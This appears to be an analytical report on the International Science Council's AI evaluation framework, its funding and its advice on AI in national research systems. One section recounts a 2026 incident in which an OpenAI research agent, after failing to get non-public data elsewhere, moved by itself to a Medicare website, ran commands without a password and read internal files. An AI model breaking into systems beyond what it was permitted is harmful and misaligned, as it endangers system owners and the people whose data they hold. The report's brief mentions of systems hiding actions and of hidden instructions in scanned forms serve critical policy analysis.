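# The International Science Council on AI: its evaluation framework and its advocacy at the United Nations

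## What is the International Science Council, and why did it take up AI?

The International Science Council (ISC) is a non-governmental organisation based in Paris. Its members are about 250 national academies of science, research councils, and international unions for disciplines such as astronomy, chemistry and mathematics. It was formed in 2018, when the International Council for Science merged with the International Social Science Council, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *International Science Council*.

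The ISC can gather scientists from many countries, publish what they conclude and press officials to read it, but it has no regulatory power, and governments can ignore its advice without penalty. In October 2023 it published a discussion paper on AI ("the 2023 discussion paper"), which set out a checklist of questions for judging any fast-moving technology ("the framework"). A revised version for policymakers ("the 2024 guide") followed in April 2024. Wen (2026), in *国际科学理事会中期会员大会聚焦以科技应对全球挑战*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, rates the ISC's reach more highly, crediting it with direct influence on the policies and rules of the United Nations, but gives no example.

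### Members and money

In *Updates from the International Science Council* (2025), Vanessa McBride, the ISC's science director, counted more than 140 national and regional organisations, more than 40 unions and associations, 70 international affiliates and 15 affiliated bodies such as research programmes and data committees. The members elect a president and a governing board and meet in a General Assembly every four years, with a midterm meeting in between.

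The ISC says it lives mainly on its members' dues, which brought in €3.05 million, or 52%, of its €5.84 million income in 2024, according to its *Draft ISC Multiannual Budget 2026–2028* (2025). Project grants brought in €2.65 million, and France, the host country, paid €100,000. France also lets the ISC use its Paris building rent-free, though that agreement expired at the end of 2024 and two years of talks had not produced a new one by November 2025. The largest grant, about €1.08 million, came from a disaster-research centre in Taipei, followed by grants from the US National Science Foundation (€533,000) and the China Association for Science and Technology (€300,000). In April 2026 the European Commission added €1.2 million over three years for running a dialogue on the principles of international research cooperation, as ERA Portal Austria reported in *EC transfers secretariat of the multilateral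 dialogue to the International Science Council* (2026).

The ISC is small for an organization that wants to speak for world science. Its staff peaked at 25 in 2023 and is now back to 21 or 22. A few members pay a large share of the dues, and the ISC lists this as a continuing risk. Its bank also refuses to handle Russian transactions, which has put about €118,000 a year from the Russian Academy of Sciences in doubt.

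The ISC's funding matters because its case for being heard on AI rests on its independence. *A guide for policy-makers* (2024) states that the ISC developed the framework independently of government and industry interests. The funding record supports the claim about industry fairly well, since no AI company appears among the funders the ISC thanks for 2022–2024 or for 2025. However, several states or their agencies help fund the ISC, and New Zealand's ambassador hosted the launch of the guide. There is no sign that any of them shaped the text, but because the ISC receives public money, "independent of government" has to mean that no government directed the work.

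### The Centre for Science Futures

Between 2022 and 2024 the International Science Council (ISC) spent its accumulated reserves on several new ventures, including a think tank, the Centre for Science Futures. The reasons go back to the pandemic. In the foreword to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the ISC's president, Peter Gluckman, and its chief executive, Salvatore Aricò, write that the leadership changed strategy in 2021 and 2022, when it concluded that the role of science in society was about to change profoundly. The ISC's traditional work of setting research agendas and helping science systems develop no longer seemed enough. Gluckman and Aricò add that persuading members, board and management of this "was not straightforward".

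The Centre studies how science and its institutions are changing, including because of AI. Mathieu Denis, who had played a large part in the 2018 merger, was responsible for its first work on this subject. According to the International Science Council's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), he was acting chief executive until the end of 2022, then headed the Centre until he left in mid-2024. The Centre's future funding looks limited. The budget line that covers its activities and a Canadian-funded project on science systems in poorer countries falls from about €324,000 in 2026 to €90,000 in 2028 (salaries are budgeted separately).

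Gluckman and Aricò write that few people foresaw how fast AI would upend the production of knowledge, and they say of the changes in general, "The Council saw it coming, and it acted." That may be fair for the pandemic-era reorientation. It is harder to accept as it stands for AI, because Gluckman has said elsewhere that other people brought the subject to him.

### A request to assess AI, and the answer

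In *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, which he gave in Paris in April 2024, Gluckman said that leading scientists, whom he did not name, had approached him about eighteen months earlier, as the debate over AI was gathering pace. They asked whether the ISC would act as an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies.

Similar ideas appeared in the Hindustan Times in March 2023, when India held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023) urged India to use its presidency to start an international study of rapid technological change and its effects. Martin Rees is an astronomer, Shivaji Sondhi a physicist, and K VijayRaghavan a biologist who had been the Indian government's principal scientific adviser. Three years later, in a passage that Telecom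 Live reposted, they explained that the major economic and scientific powers needed a shared understanding of what was happening before anyone could act effectively. By then their request was more modest. In the Hindustan Times' *Dealing with the tsunami of AI and other new tech* (2026), they asked individual governments to appoint senior science and technology advisers who would analyse and forecast transformative technologies.

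That article is good evidence that senior scientists wanted an international body to study AI, but it does not show why the ISC acted. The 2024 guide cites it only in a footnote to a sentence about the range of fears that AI provokes, from harm to individuals to rivalry between states. Gluckman did not mention the article in Paris, and by his dating the scientists had approached him some months before it came out.

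The ISC discussed the request with policymakers and academics in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels. Gluckman called the idea "superficially appealing" but said the talks had shown it to be impractical. The ISC put this more gently in the guide, where it wrote that it had considered a non-governmental assessment process and concluded that its most useful contribution would be an analytical framework that others could use, including in any later formal assessment.

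When the ISC took up AI, UNESCO, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and others had already published broad principles for it, and some governments had begun to regulate it. But the ISC saw little to help officials apply a principle such as fairness when making a decision about a particular system. It also thought AI was developing too fast, and in too many different uses, for a generic or prescriptive answer to keep working. And it judged that most participants in the debate came from industry or the political circles of the major technological powers, which left room for a body of scientists from around the world.

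This doesn't explain why an assessment was impractical, and neither Gluckman's speech nor the guide estimates what one would cost. The ISC's budget may be part of the reason. Assessing AI would require people who could continually examine new systems as companies release them, and the ISC had about 25 staff for all its work, from polar research to gender equality in academies. The ISC also observed in the guide that developers release digital technologies very soon after building them, so some properties show up only after release. An assessor without access to systems before release would always be late. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the ISC's choice of a checklist, which costs little to produce and leaves the assessment to whoever uses it.

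### Gluckman and the work on digital wellbeing

The framework reflects Gluckman's career. He was chief science adviser to successive prime ministers of New Zealand, has led the ISC since October 2021, and also directs Koi Tū, a New Zealand think tank. Hema Sridhar, Koi Tū's adviser on technological futures, led the writing team, and Koi Tū's *NZ researchers drive work on international AI framework* names her and Gluckman as lead authors. The framework thus began with two colleagues in one country, who then sought comments from elsewhere, although the ISC presents it as the product of its worldwide membership.

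In Paris, Gluckman traced the framework's origins to New Zealand's early use of big data in social policy, about fifteen years earlier. He said officials there had faced social and ethical questions from the start, and the OECD then asked a New Zealand team he led to work out how to think about technology and society together. The team worked through the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, an association of people who bring scientific evidence to governments. In 2018 the network published a report by Gluckman and Kristiann Allen on how rapid digital change affects wellbeing.

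Like that report, the framework covers people's lives before it covers machines. Its first group of questions concerns the wellbeing of individuals, then of social and civic life. For the more technical side, the ISC drew on the OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems. The ISC considered both sources too narrow because they had been written for more limited purposes, and it wanted to cover the whole range of effects in one place.

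His view of AI governance follows from the same background. He told the Paris audience that high-level principles are easy to write and have little practical effect. He called it "almost meaningless" to jump from there to general talk of regulation when the technology moves so fast, because nobody has yet said what they would regulate or why. He wants officials to look at a specific application in its setting, and to go through every heading even when most seem irrelevant. He compares this to a pilot running through the checklist before take-off even if she expects to find nothing wrong.

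He gives science advice a supporting role. Scientists can help decision-makers consider more consequences and can replace exaggeration with graded judgements, but governments still choose whether to restrict or encourage a technology. He called the framework neither dogmatic nor definitive, and said it is meant to be neutral between ideologies and cultures. In Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*, issued the week before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, he warned against letting governments and industry alone capture the discussion.

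Gluckman said in both Koi Tū releases that history shows all technologies get used, for good purposes and bad, so the task is to favour the good ones. He also thinks the idea of a bad use has grown. It once meant a weapon, but now includes damage to mental health, society and democracy. His premise that all technologies get used needs more argument than he gives it. If it is true, it is hard to see when an official working through the checklist could reasonably conclude that a system should not exist. Gluckman does want governments to ask whether to permit a given technology or use. The guide goes further and recommends a "relatively precautionary approach", on the ground that some harms could be existential in scale. The two positions are just about compatible if precaution applies to particular uses and not to the technology as a whole. The ISC has not made that distinction explicit.

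### A new president and a shift of emphasis

Gluckman's term as president was due to end in October 2026. *以科学为舟赴美好未来* (Dai, 2026), a report on the ISC's midterm meeting in Beijing from 19 to 23 October, still lists him as president and Robbert Dijkgraaf as president-elect. By the ISC's timetable, Dijkgraaf is now president. He is a Dutch mathematical physicist known for his work on string theory. He directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and then was the Netherlands' minister of education, culture and science from 2022 to 2024.

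Dijkgraaf has so far talked about AI mainly as a research tool. In *Global Science in a Fractured World* (Dijkgraaf, 2026), his slides for a meeting of European academies in Warsaw, he listed AI with gene editing and quantum technology among the tools that promise major breakthroughs, and asked whether AI might speed up discovery tenfold. Slides are weak evidence of his policy as president.

The ISC's concerns had shifted before the handover. In 2023 and 2024 it asked how a government should judge a new technology. By 2026 Gluckman and Aricò were writing about AI's effect on knowledge. They argued in the annual report that much of what AI generates passes for knowledge although no evidence supports it, and that trust in science and public institutions will increasingly depend on whether people can tell evidence from opinion.

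The Beijing meeting took up the same worry. On 21 October the organisers released a Beijing Science Declaration, whose AI provisions Sun (2026), in *《北京科学宣言》发布*, set out for China News Service. Its drafters contend that the worldwide debate on AI has largely overlooked the effects on researchers and on knowledge as a public good. They ask for:

- shared norms for the use of AI in research, fitted to each discipline, so that others can trace, check and reproduce the results;
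- AI in research that serves the public interest and does not open new digital divides;
- common rules and ethical principles for using AI to produce knowledge;
- AI governance that rests on scientific evidence and involves social scientists from the outset;
- wider international cooperation through training and exchange.

Zuo (2026), who took part in the consultation on the Beijing Science Declaration, writes in *《北京科学宣言》* that AI has an especially prominent place in the text. She also reports that people at the meeting openly doubted whether scientists fully understand how large language models work internally.

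The declaration's general position on governance is close to that of the 2024 guide, which also stresses evidence, social science and effects well beyond the technical. Its call for common rules is new. In the guide the ISC declined to prescribe any regulatory regime, whereas the declaration calls for agreed limits on how scientists use AI, an area where academies and unions have some authority. It is less clear how far the declaration binds the ISC. The text came out of discussions among scientists, heads of scientific organisations and policymakers at a meeting convened by the ISC. Four Chinese bodies helped to stage the meeting, including the Beijing city government and the China Association for Science and Technology, which also helps fund the ISC.

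## What does the framework ask about a technology, and how useful is it?

An official who accepts every published principle for AI may still not know whether a hospital should buy a particular diagnostic tool. The International Science Council calls the distance between a principle and a working rule an "ontological gap". It considers existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act, more enforceable than principles but somewhat narrow.

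With the framework, the ISC tries to help officials close that gap. It is a table that anyone can download as an editable spreadsheet. Each row holds a criterion and one or more example questions, and the ISC expects users to add questions that fit their own situation. For the principle that AI should respect privacy, the example questions are whether responsibility for protecting it is spread among several parties, and what people are assuming about the use of personal data. An official can do more with those questions than with the principle, but she still has to find the answers and decide which ones are acceptable.

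### The five groups

The 2024 guide has 74 criteria, which the ISC sorts into five groups.

**Wellbeing** is the largest group and covers individuals, social life and civic life. Its questions include "Is there an effect on meaningful human contact, including emotional relationships?" and "Are the methods used to discern what is true still applicable?" Other criteria concern mental health, the news media and the rule of law.

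**Trade and economy** mixes descriptive questions with forecasts. An engineer could answer "How technically mature is the system?", but answering "Are existing digital inequalities exacerbated or new ones created?" would take a research project.

**Environment** has only two criteria. One is whether the system uses more energy and resources than it saves. The other is whether its energy comes from renewable sources or fossil fuels.

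**Geopolitics** includes the question "Is there a possibility for both military application as well as civilian use?" Users of the framework also consider whether technology companies now hold power that once belonged to states.

**Technology** covers a system's data, model and tasks. Its questions include "Is the dataset fit for purpose?" and "How autonomous are the system's actions and what role do humans play?"

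The ISC marks the source of each criterion. Some come from the OECD's 2022 classification of AI systems and others from Gluckman and Allen's 2018 report on digital wellbeing. The ISC labels the rest "new" and attributes them to consultation and a literature review.

| Group | Criteria | From the OECD | From the wellbeing report | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 29 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Trade and economy | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
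| Environment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Technology | 27 | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 38 | 17 | 19 |

About three-quarters of the framework comes from two earlier documents. The ISC's main contributions were to add material on geopolitics and the environment and to gather everything in one place.

The International Science Council (ISC) says the framework is "immediately transferable" to fields such as quantum technology and synthetic biology. But in a footnote to its guide, it acknowledges that the technological criteria, which make up 27 of the 74, are specific to AI and need revising for any other technology. Someone assessing an engineered microbe could keep most of the questions about society but would have to write new technical ones.

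### No scores, weights or thresholds

The ISC wants users to examine every criterion and gives none priority. It supplies no scores or weights, and no combination of answers leads to approval or refusal.

There is a reasonable case for leaving out weights and a total score. The ISC wants people with different values to be able to use the same list, and a weighting that suited a welfare office in Denmark might be wrong for a hospital in Kenya. A total score can also hide one unacceptable harm behind many small benefits. A checklist helps mainly by making people look at things they would otherwise skip, and it can do this without scores.

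The drawback is that two competent officials can go through all 74 rows and reach opposite decisions, and nothing in the framework would show which of them was wrong. The framework also gives the format of the data the same weight as the risk of disrupting essential services. Gluckman's comparison with a pilot's checklist is therefore weaker than it looks. Each item on a pilot's list has a correct state that the pilot can check before take-off, but there is no correct state to check for some of the ISC's criteria, such as whether large language models could change the course of human evolution.

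The ISC suggests that governments could use the framework to define "appropriate risk thresholds" for their own AI systems, but it offers no method for doing so. It also calls the list a "validated common taxonomy" without describing any validation. Some commenters on the first version proposed case studies, which would have been the closest thing to a test, but the ISC declined. It wrote that case studies would be a significant undertaking and might confine how different groups saw the framework, and that policymakers and local experts were better placed to do them. The worry about confining users is fair for a single case study, but three or four from different countries would have addressed it and might have exposed the gaps described below.

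### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The first version was the International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023). It had 66 criteria. The 2024 guide adds ten and drops two. The additions are:

- in wellbeing: self-expression, human-machine interaction, social licence (whether the public accepts a use), Indigenous knowledge and the scientific system;
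- in trade and economy: interoperability and the AI divide;
- in geopolitics: dual use, and the fragmentation of the global order into blocs with different rules;
- in environment: the source of a system's energy.

Two criteria disappeared, "Equity" and "Trade and trade agreements". Interoperability replaces part of the trade criterion. The AI divide is a poorer substitute for equity, because it covers digital inequality but not the economic, social, educational and geographical inequality that the old criterion also included.

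Some of the rewording matters more than the additions. In 2023 the ISC asked whether standards or methods existed to evaluate a system's output "or deal with unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody planned. The 2024 version of the question covers only output. The ISC gives no reason for the cut, which is odd because the guide still warns that some properties may become apparent only after release. The guide keeps two related questions, on whether anyone can predict jumps in capability and whether a model acquires abilities in use, but neither covers methods for dealing with unforeseen properties.

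The human rights question also changed. In 2023 it was whether a system could affect human rights, "and in what direction". It is now whether the system affects them "fundamentally", which sets a higher bar and no longer prompts the user to look for improvements.

The 2023 paper suggests five uses for the framework, and the guide suggests seven. Both suggest using it to link principles to assessment, provide a basis for impact assessments, test ethical principles and find gaps in existing law. The 2023 paper also lists applying the framework to other technologies. The guide drops that use and adds scanning for future risks, guiding governments' own use of AI, and supporting public debate.

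In the 2023 paper, the ISC also raised the possibility of an expert working group, diverse in discipline, geography and demography, to develop the framework further if the response justified it. The ISC describes the response as overwhelming, yet the 2024 guide does not mention the group. Gluckman and Sridhar drafted both versions, and the ISC added one person to those it thanks by name, the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The ISC therefore seems to have revised the framework without a working group, and it is unclear whether it ever formed one. A small change in wording also supports this reading. In 2023 the ISC said its most useful contribution would be to "produce and maintain" a framework, but in 2024 it said only "produce".

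### A health agency considers an AI agent

The ISC published no worked example, so here is a hypothetical one. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian National Audit Office says the agency holds data on about 27.5 million Australians across Medicare, welfare and child support. The agency already uses AI to check uploaded documents for missing pages and to sort scanned images, according to its *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose an agency like this now wants an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, to read incoming forms and update people's records.

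The answers can be tested against a real incident. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, the agent turned to the Medicare site. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

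At first there was some doubt about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's own code directed visitors to an entrance that needed no login. The documents released in November show that Services Australia had by then confirmed a vulnerability.

The table takes eight criteria, states what the imaginary agency would have to settle under each, and compares that with what happened in June.

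| Criterion | What the agency would have to settle | Relevance to the June breach |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on critical activities | Whether claims and payments would stop if the agent failed | Low: the site publishes statistics and pays nobody |
| Identifiability of personal data | Whether the agent can work without names (mostly not, since it must update the right file) | Low: no sign that it reached personal data |
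| Privacy | Who answers for the data when the agency and an AI company both handle it | Low, for the same reason |
| Optionality | Whether patients can opt out or have errors corrected | None |
| Rule of law | Who is accountable if the agent corrupts a record | High: the government had to seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence |
| Level of autonomy | Which steps the agent may take without approval | High: it moved to a new target by itself when the first attempt failed |
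| Human involvement | Who oversees the agent and decides when to use it | High: OpenAI documented the incident almost two months later |
| Evaluation | How to check the agent's output | Low: a correct report on medical spending would not reveal how the agent got its data |

Of the eight criteria, the three on autonomy, human involvement and evaluation lead to the right subject. An agency that took the autonomy question seriously would want a list of permitted actions, and one that took human involvement seriously would want somebody watching the logs. The evaluation criterion is the disappointing one because it covers what a system produces but not how it behaves along the way. The wording that the ISC cut in 2024 would have come closer to covering that behavior.

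Services Australia, however, would have had no reason to use the framework before the breach, because its staff had not chosen the agent and did not know it existed. The ISC's questions are for people considering a technology, and here the risk came from another organisation's technology. OpenAI could have gone through the questions before it gave the agent internet access, and the ISC does include developers among the framework's intended users. For agencies exposed to other organisations' AI, the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* is more relevant. It warns that the most advanced AI makes old systems and known vulnerabilities more dangerous, which applies whether or not an agency uses AI itself.

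### What no criterion covers

None of the 74 criteria calls for testing for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The dual-use question covers military applications, and the agent in June was doing a routine research task.

The framework also omits deceptive behaviour. One criterion covers systems that manipulate a user's identity or values or spread disinformation, but none covers a system that conceals its actions from the people running it or behaves well only when it detects a test. No deception was reported in the Medicare case, but an agency handing over its records would want to know about such behaviour.

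The framework's most surprising omission is ordinary computer security. In guidance for cyber defenders, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), lists three ways a badly designed AI system can open a path for attackers: excessive access to other systems, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. The ISC's questions on autonomy touch on the third. Nothing in the framework prompts the imaginary agency to ask which databases its agent can open, or what the agent would do if a scanned form contained hidden instructions.

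The framework also contains nothing on reporting incidents. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Australia now plans a regulator and binding standards for companies with the most advanced models. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would require security controls throughout development and use, and rapid notification of "misaligned behavior" (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). These requirements match the gaps in the framework fairly closely.

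The ISC's list should have a row for losing control of a system, because the ISC presented the framework as covering all aspects of the technology and justified its precautionary approach partly by harms that could be existential. However, few public bodies were thinking about autonomous agents in April 2024, and the ISC did tell users to expand the list.

### Other tools, and the EU AI Act

The OECD's more modest classification describes an AI system under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, model, and task and output. The ISC adopted the last four names almost unchanged. An official who only needs to record the type of system could finish sooner with the OECD's version. The ISC's is better for a government that wants to consider a technology's effects on society or on relations between states, though the questions it adds on those subjects are harder to answer.

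The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is closer to what the imaginary agency needs. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The ISC's list would help with mapping, where an organisation works out whom a system might affect and how. The ISC has no equivalent of the other three functions, under which the organisation assigns responsibility, tests the system (including its security), decides whether to go ahead, and prepares to switch it off and report incidents. The ISC is not unusual in leaving the user to set a threshold for acceptable risk, since the American standard does the same.

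The ISC hoped that its framework would feed into legally required assessments. The guide states that the EU AI Act requires organisations that provide or adopt AI tools to carry out an impact assessment. The ISC's *Unlocking the Future* (2024), an article promoting the guide, repeats the claim.

The ISC's sentence about the EU's AI Act is too broad. Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights only for certain high-risk systems, and only from certain users. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Companies that supply high-risk systems have different duties, including managing risk and checking that the product conforms to the rules. The ISC's sentence appeared word for word in the 2023 paper, when the Act was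 still a draft, and nobody seems to have revisited it. The Act scheduled most of its high-risk rules for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

A European health agency would come under Article 27 if its AI agent helped decide who was entitled to care, but perhaps not if the agent only filed forms. If Article 27 applied, the ISC's questions about affected groups and human involvement would help the agency prepare. The agency would also have to set out what it would do if something went wrong, which the framework has no row for.

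### Reception and use

Almost everything known about the feedback comes from the ISC. It reports "significant support from many experts and policy-makers" for the 2023 paper, but does not give the number of replies or quote a critic. The only substantive comment it describes, apart from the request for case studies, is that many effects belong under several headings. Disinformation, for instance, harms individuals, and states also use it as a weapon against each other. Before publishing, the ISC consulted Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan, the three scientists who had called for an international study of technological change, as well as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. They were well informed, but they were not independent reviewers because they had helped with the draft.

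The 2024 launch got some attention in the trade press. Wright (2024), in *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, summarised the guide for the technology site iStart and quoted Gluckman at length. She quoted no outside expert and did not try the checklist on a technology, so her article is not evidence of the framework's quality.

The ISC timed the release for a meeting of OECD science ministers in Paris and planned to share the guide at their working lunch on AI. A year later, *Science and AI for the SDGs*, its slides for a UN forum on science and technology, still promoted the spreadsheet to officials. Neither the slides nor the ISC's launch material names a government that has used it, though that is where one would most expect to find an example. Some officials may still have used it, since anyone can download the file without telling the ISC.

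They may also have already had a national tool. Australia's health department assesses its uses of AI with the federal government's own impact assessment tool and ethics principles, according to a statement posted online by ANU Cybernetics, part of the Australian National University. A department with such a tool has less reason to adopt a second checklist, unless it wants the wider questions about society and geopolitics that the ISC added.

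## What does the ISC advise countries to do about AI in their own research systems?

The ISC wants governments to plan for AI in science separately from AI in the rest of the economy. It advises them to include rules for research in their national AI strategies, share computing power with neighbours if they can't afford their own, manage research data, train and retain researchers, and change how funders judge proposals. The advice is sensible, but the ISC doesn't estimate what it would cost or say which steps should come first, and most of the evidence is testimony from people who work in the systems they describe.

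The Centre for Science Futures began its AI for Science project in September 2023. The project's main output is a working paper, now in its third edition. The first edition, *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (Castle, Denis and Samandar Eweis, 2024), argued that most national AI strategies made broad statements about science without working out what these meant for universities and laboratories. Officials who had to prepare for AI were relying largely on speculation and knew little about what countries of similar size were doing.

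### How the ISC gathered its evidence

The ISC first worked with the analysis service Nature Research Intelligence to search a publications database with more than 30 keywords, which found over 1,600 documents. The team picked the 180 most relevant and used them to find similar ones. It ended up with 317 documents from 2018 to 2023, of which only 18 were policy documents.

From these the team drew a list of 45 issues, which the International Science Council also published separately as *Critical Issues for the Uptake of AI in Science* (2024). Some entries are general, such as the need to make AI more sustainable. Others are questions that a ministry might miss, such as whether funders will start to reward access to AI instead of scientific merit, and so close off research that doesn't use it, or who is responsible for fabricated results when an AI system is at fault.

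Britain and the United States supplied the most publications. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that most of the important national planning documents do not appear in international publication databases. The list therefore mostly reflects what academics, many of them in rich countries, were worrying about in 2023, and the ISC needed the case studies to find out what governments were doing.

Each case study is a short essay by someone who works on the country's AI strategy for science or can observe it closely. The Centre gave the writers guidelines, reviewed their drafts itself and discussed changes with them. It chose the countries "somewhat opportunistically", through its own contacts. It looked for small and medium-sized countries because they also contribute to science, and because their officials may have little to learn from an AI superpower's budget. However, the first twelve countries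 also included China, India and Brazil.

The Centre also held regional workshops with local partners. The first, in Kuala Lumpur in October 2023, brought together people from 12 countries in Asia and the Pacific, some of which then contributed case studies. The slides for the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2024) describe closed, full-day meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That probably made officials franker, but outsiders can't check what they said. The Santiago workshop took place on 11 April 2024, two weeks after the first edition came out, so it could inform only later editions. Workshops in Muscat and Nairobi followed.

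In the first edition, Castle and colleagues thank Simon See of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, for "critical inputs and guidance". The acknowledgement should explain more fully what he contributed, because the project went on to urge governments to invest in computing power. NVIDIA does not appear among the ISC's funders, and nothing suggests that See swayed the conclusions.

### The later editions

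The second edition added Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Pakistan, Palestine, Panama and South Africa, and updated four case studies. The ISC launched it on 3 April 2025, according to the Global Young Academy's *ISC online session AI in national research ecosystems* (2025). The third and last edition, the International Science Council's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2026), came out in February 2026 and added Egypt, Fiji, Hungary, Kenya, Namibia, Romania, Rwanda and Singapore, for a total of 26 countries.

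In 2024 the ISC named 14 countries for the next edition, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Nigeria. Of the 14, only Panama, Romania, Rwanda and South Africa ever appeared.

The third edition is the most useful because it draws six lessons from the whole collection and recommends actions for five of them. It also has a chart that rates each country's AI strategy, computing, workforce planning and funding as mature, emerging or absent, though the ISC gives no criteria for the ratings. Much of the older material is unchanged. The literature review still dates from September 2023, and the 2024 Uzbek case study still uses figures from 2021.

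### Findings and advice

Many of the countries have an AI strategy, but few have set standards for authorship, for disclosing the use of AI or for reproducing results. The ISC recommends putting such guidance into national strategies and tracking how AI affects research methods, careers and funding. But a strategy can change very little. Mariza Ferro and Gilberto Almeida, who wrote the Brazilian case study, complain that their country's 2021 strategy was vague and had not substantially achieved any specific goal.

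**Computing power.** The ISC calls access to computing a "decisive constraint", especially in poorer countries and small island states. Many of them rent capacity from foreign companies or depend on donors, so their research is at risk if prices rise or a donor leaves. The ISC recommends investing in domestic or regional facilities. *Leading the Pacific Islands* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) reports that Fiji has gaps in high-performance computing even though 85% of the country is online. The Lowy Institute's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership* describes Fiji as an emerging regional leader in AI, so its neighbours may need shared facilities even more.

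Almost all the countries struggle with the quality of their research data, common formats and moving data across borders. Namibia has no comprehensive data protection law. The ISC wants governments to pay for curation and secure repositories, and to harmonise their rules on mining published text and on who owns what a machine generates.

Every country reports a shortage of people who know both AI and a scientific field. Low pay and poor facilities drive some of the best abroad. The ISC recommends training in ethics and in checking AI's output, cross-sector fellowships, and incentives for researchers who trained abroad to stay in public institutions.

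Some contributors warn that funding reviewers tend to favour proposals that use AI, which helps countries that are already good at it. Rodrigo Durán, who heads Chile's Centre of Artificial Intelligence, expects the opposite in Chile. He writes that many Chilean reviewers lack the training to judge what AI adds to a project, so they are likely to prefer more orthodox work. The ISC recommends guarding against bias towards AI and continuing to fund fields where AI isn't central, but it says little about reviewers who cannot assess AI.

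**Ethics.** Australia has one of the few concrete rules in the collection. Its two main research councils forbid reviewers to use generative AI when assessing grant applications, mainly to protect confidentiality. The councils advise applicants to be careful with it but set no specific restrictions.

**Environment.** In September 2024 the ISC noted that countries barely mentioned sustainability. It published a primer on the environmental impact of AI in science in October 2025, but found much the same in 2026. The lesson on the environment is the only one without a list of recommended actions.

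The ISC doesn't estimate what any of its recommendations would cost or say which a poor country should follow first, so a ministry could agree with all of them and still not know where to start. Knowing what to do first matters more than having a full list for a country like Benin, which put the cost of its entire AI and big data strategy at USD 7.7 million over five years and was still looking to the state, companies and foreign donors for the money.

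### Singapore, Chile and Rwanda

*Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) describes the richest system in this comparison. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid also wrote about Fiji. *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (Hanyurwimfura, 2026) covers Rwanda. Durán's account of Chile is two years older, so some of its details may have changed.

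| | Singapore | Chile | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | SGD 120 million for AI in science, announced in 2024 | USD 1.14 billion for all research and development in 2021, or 0.36% of GDP | No total given; local funding still developing |
| Computing | More than SGD 500 million for high-performance computing and shared data | No large national facility open to all academics | A high-performance computer at the University of Rwanda, but too little capacity overall |
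| Skills | Over 600 graduates of a nine-month AI apprenticeship; still relies on foreign experts | Academic pay has become less competitive | Too few AI researchers and engineers |
| Data | National framework for sharing data; guidance for individual disciplines still emerging | Open-data policy since 2022, but researchers are reluctant to share | No open-data policies or common standards |
| Rules | Guidelines on responsible AI in research funding | National AI policy is not binding | National AI policy, with no clear means of enforcement |

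Computing power is easier to buy than talent. Singapore's programme for AI in science alone is worth more than ten times Benin's whole AI strategy, yet Forbes and colleagues call Singapore's talent shortage acute, despite training programmes that go back to 2017.

Chile's difficulty has less to do with poverty and more to do with a lack of research priorities. About 87% of its public research money goes to projects in whatever field the applicants choose, and nobody has told universities to move towards AI. Durán treats this as a weakness, which it probably is for building shared computers. But he also reports that Chilean publications have close to the average impact for the OECD, on roughly a seventh of the relative spending. Redirecting much of this money to AI could damage a system that works rather well, and would go against the ISC's advice to protect other fields.

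Rwanda's plans for AI far exceed its research capacity. The government plans 50 AI applications in areas such as health and farming, and a minister has set a target for AI to contribute up to 6% of GDP. Hanyurwimfura recommends research hubs, better data systems and more training, but these all require computers and staff that he says the country lacks. He also notes that foreign collaborations tend to end when a project does. For Rwanda, a shared regional facility with long-term funding looks like the most useful of the ISC's suggestions.

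### The Canadian grant

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, supported the first edition. A three-year IDRC grant that runs to mid-2027 now funds Science Systems Futures, a broader project the ISC launched in May 2024.

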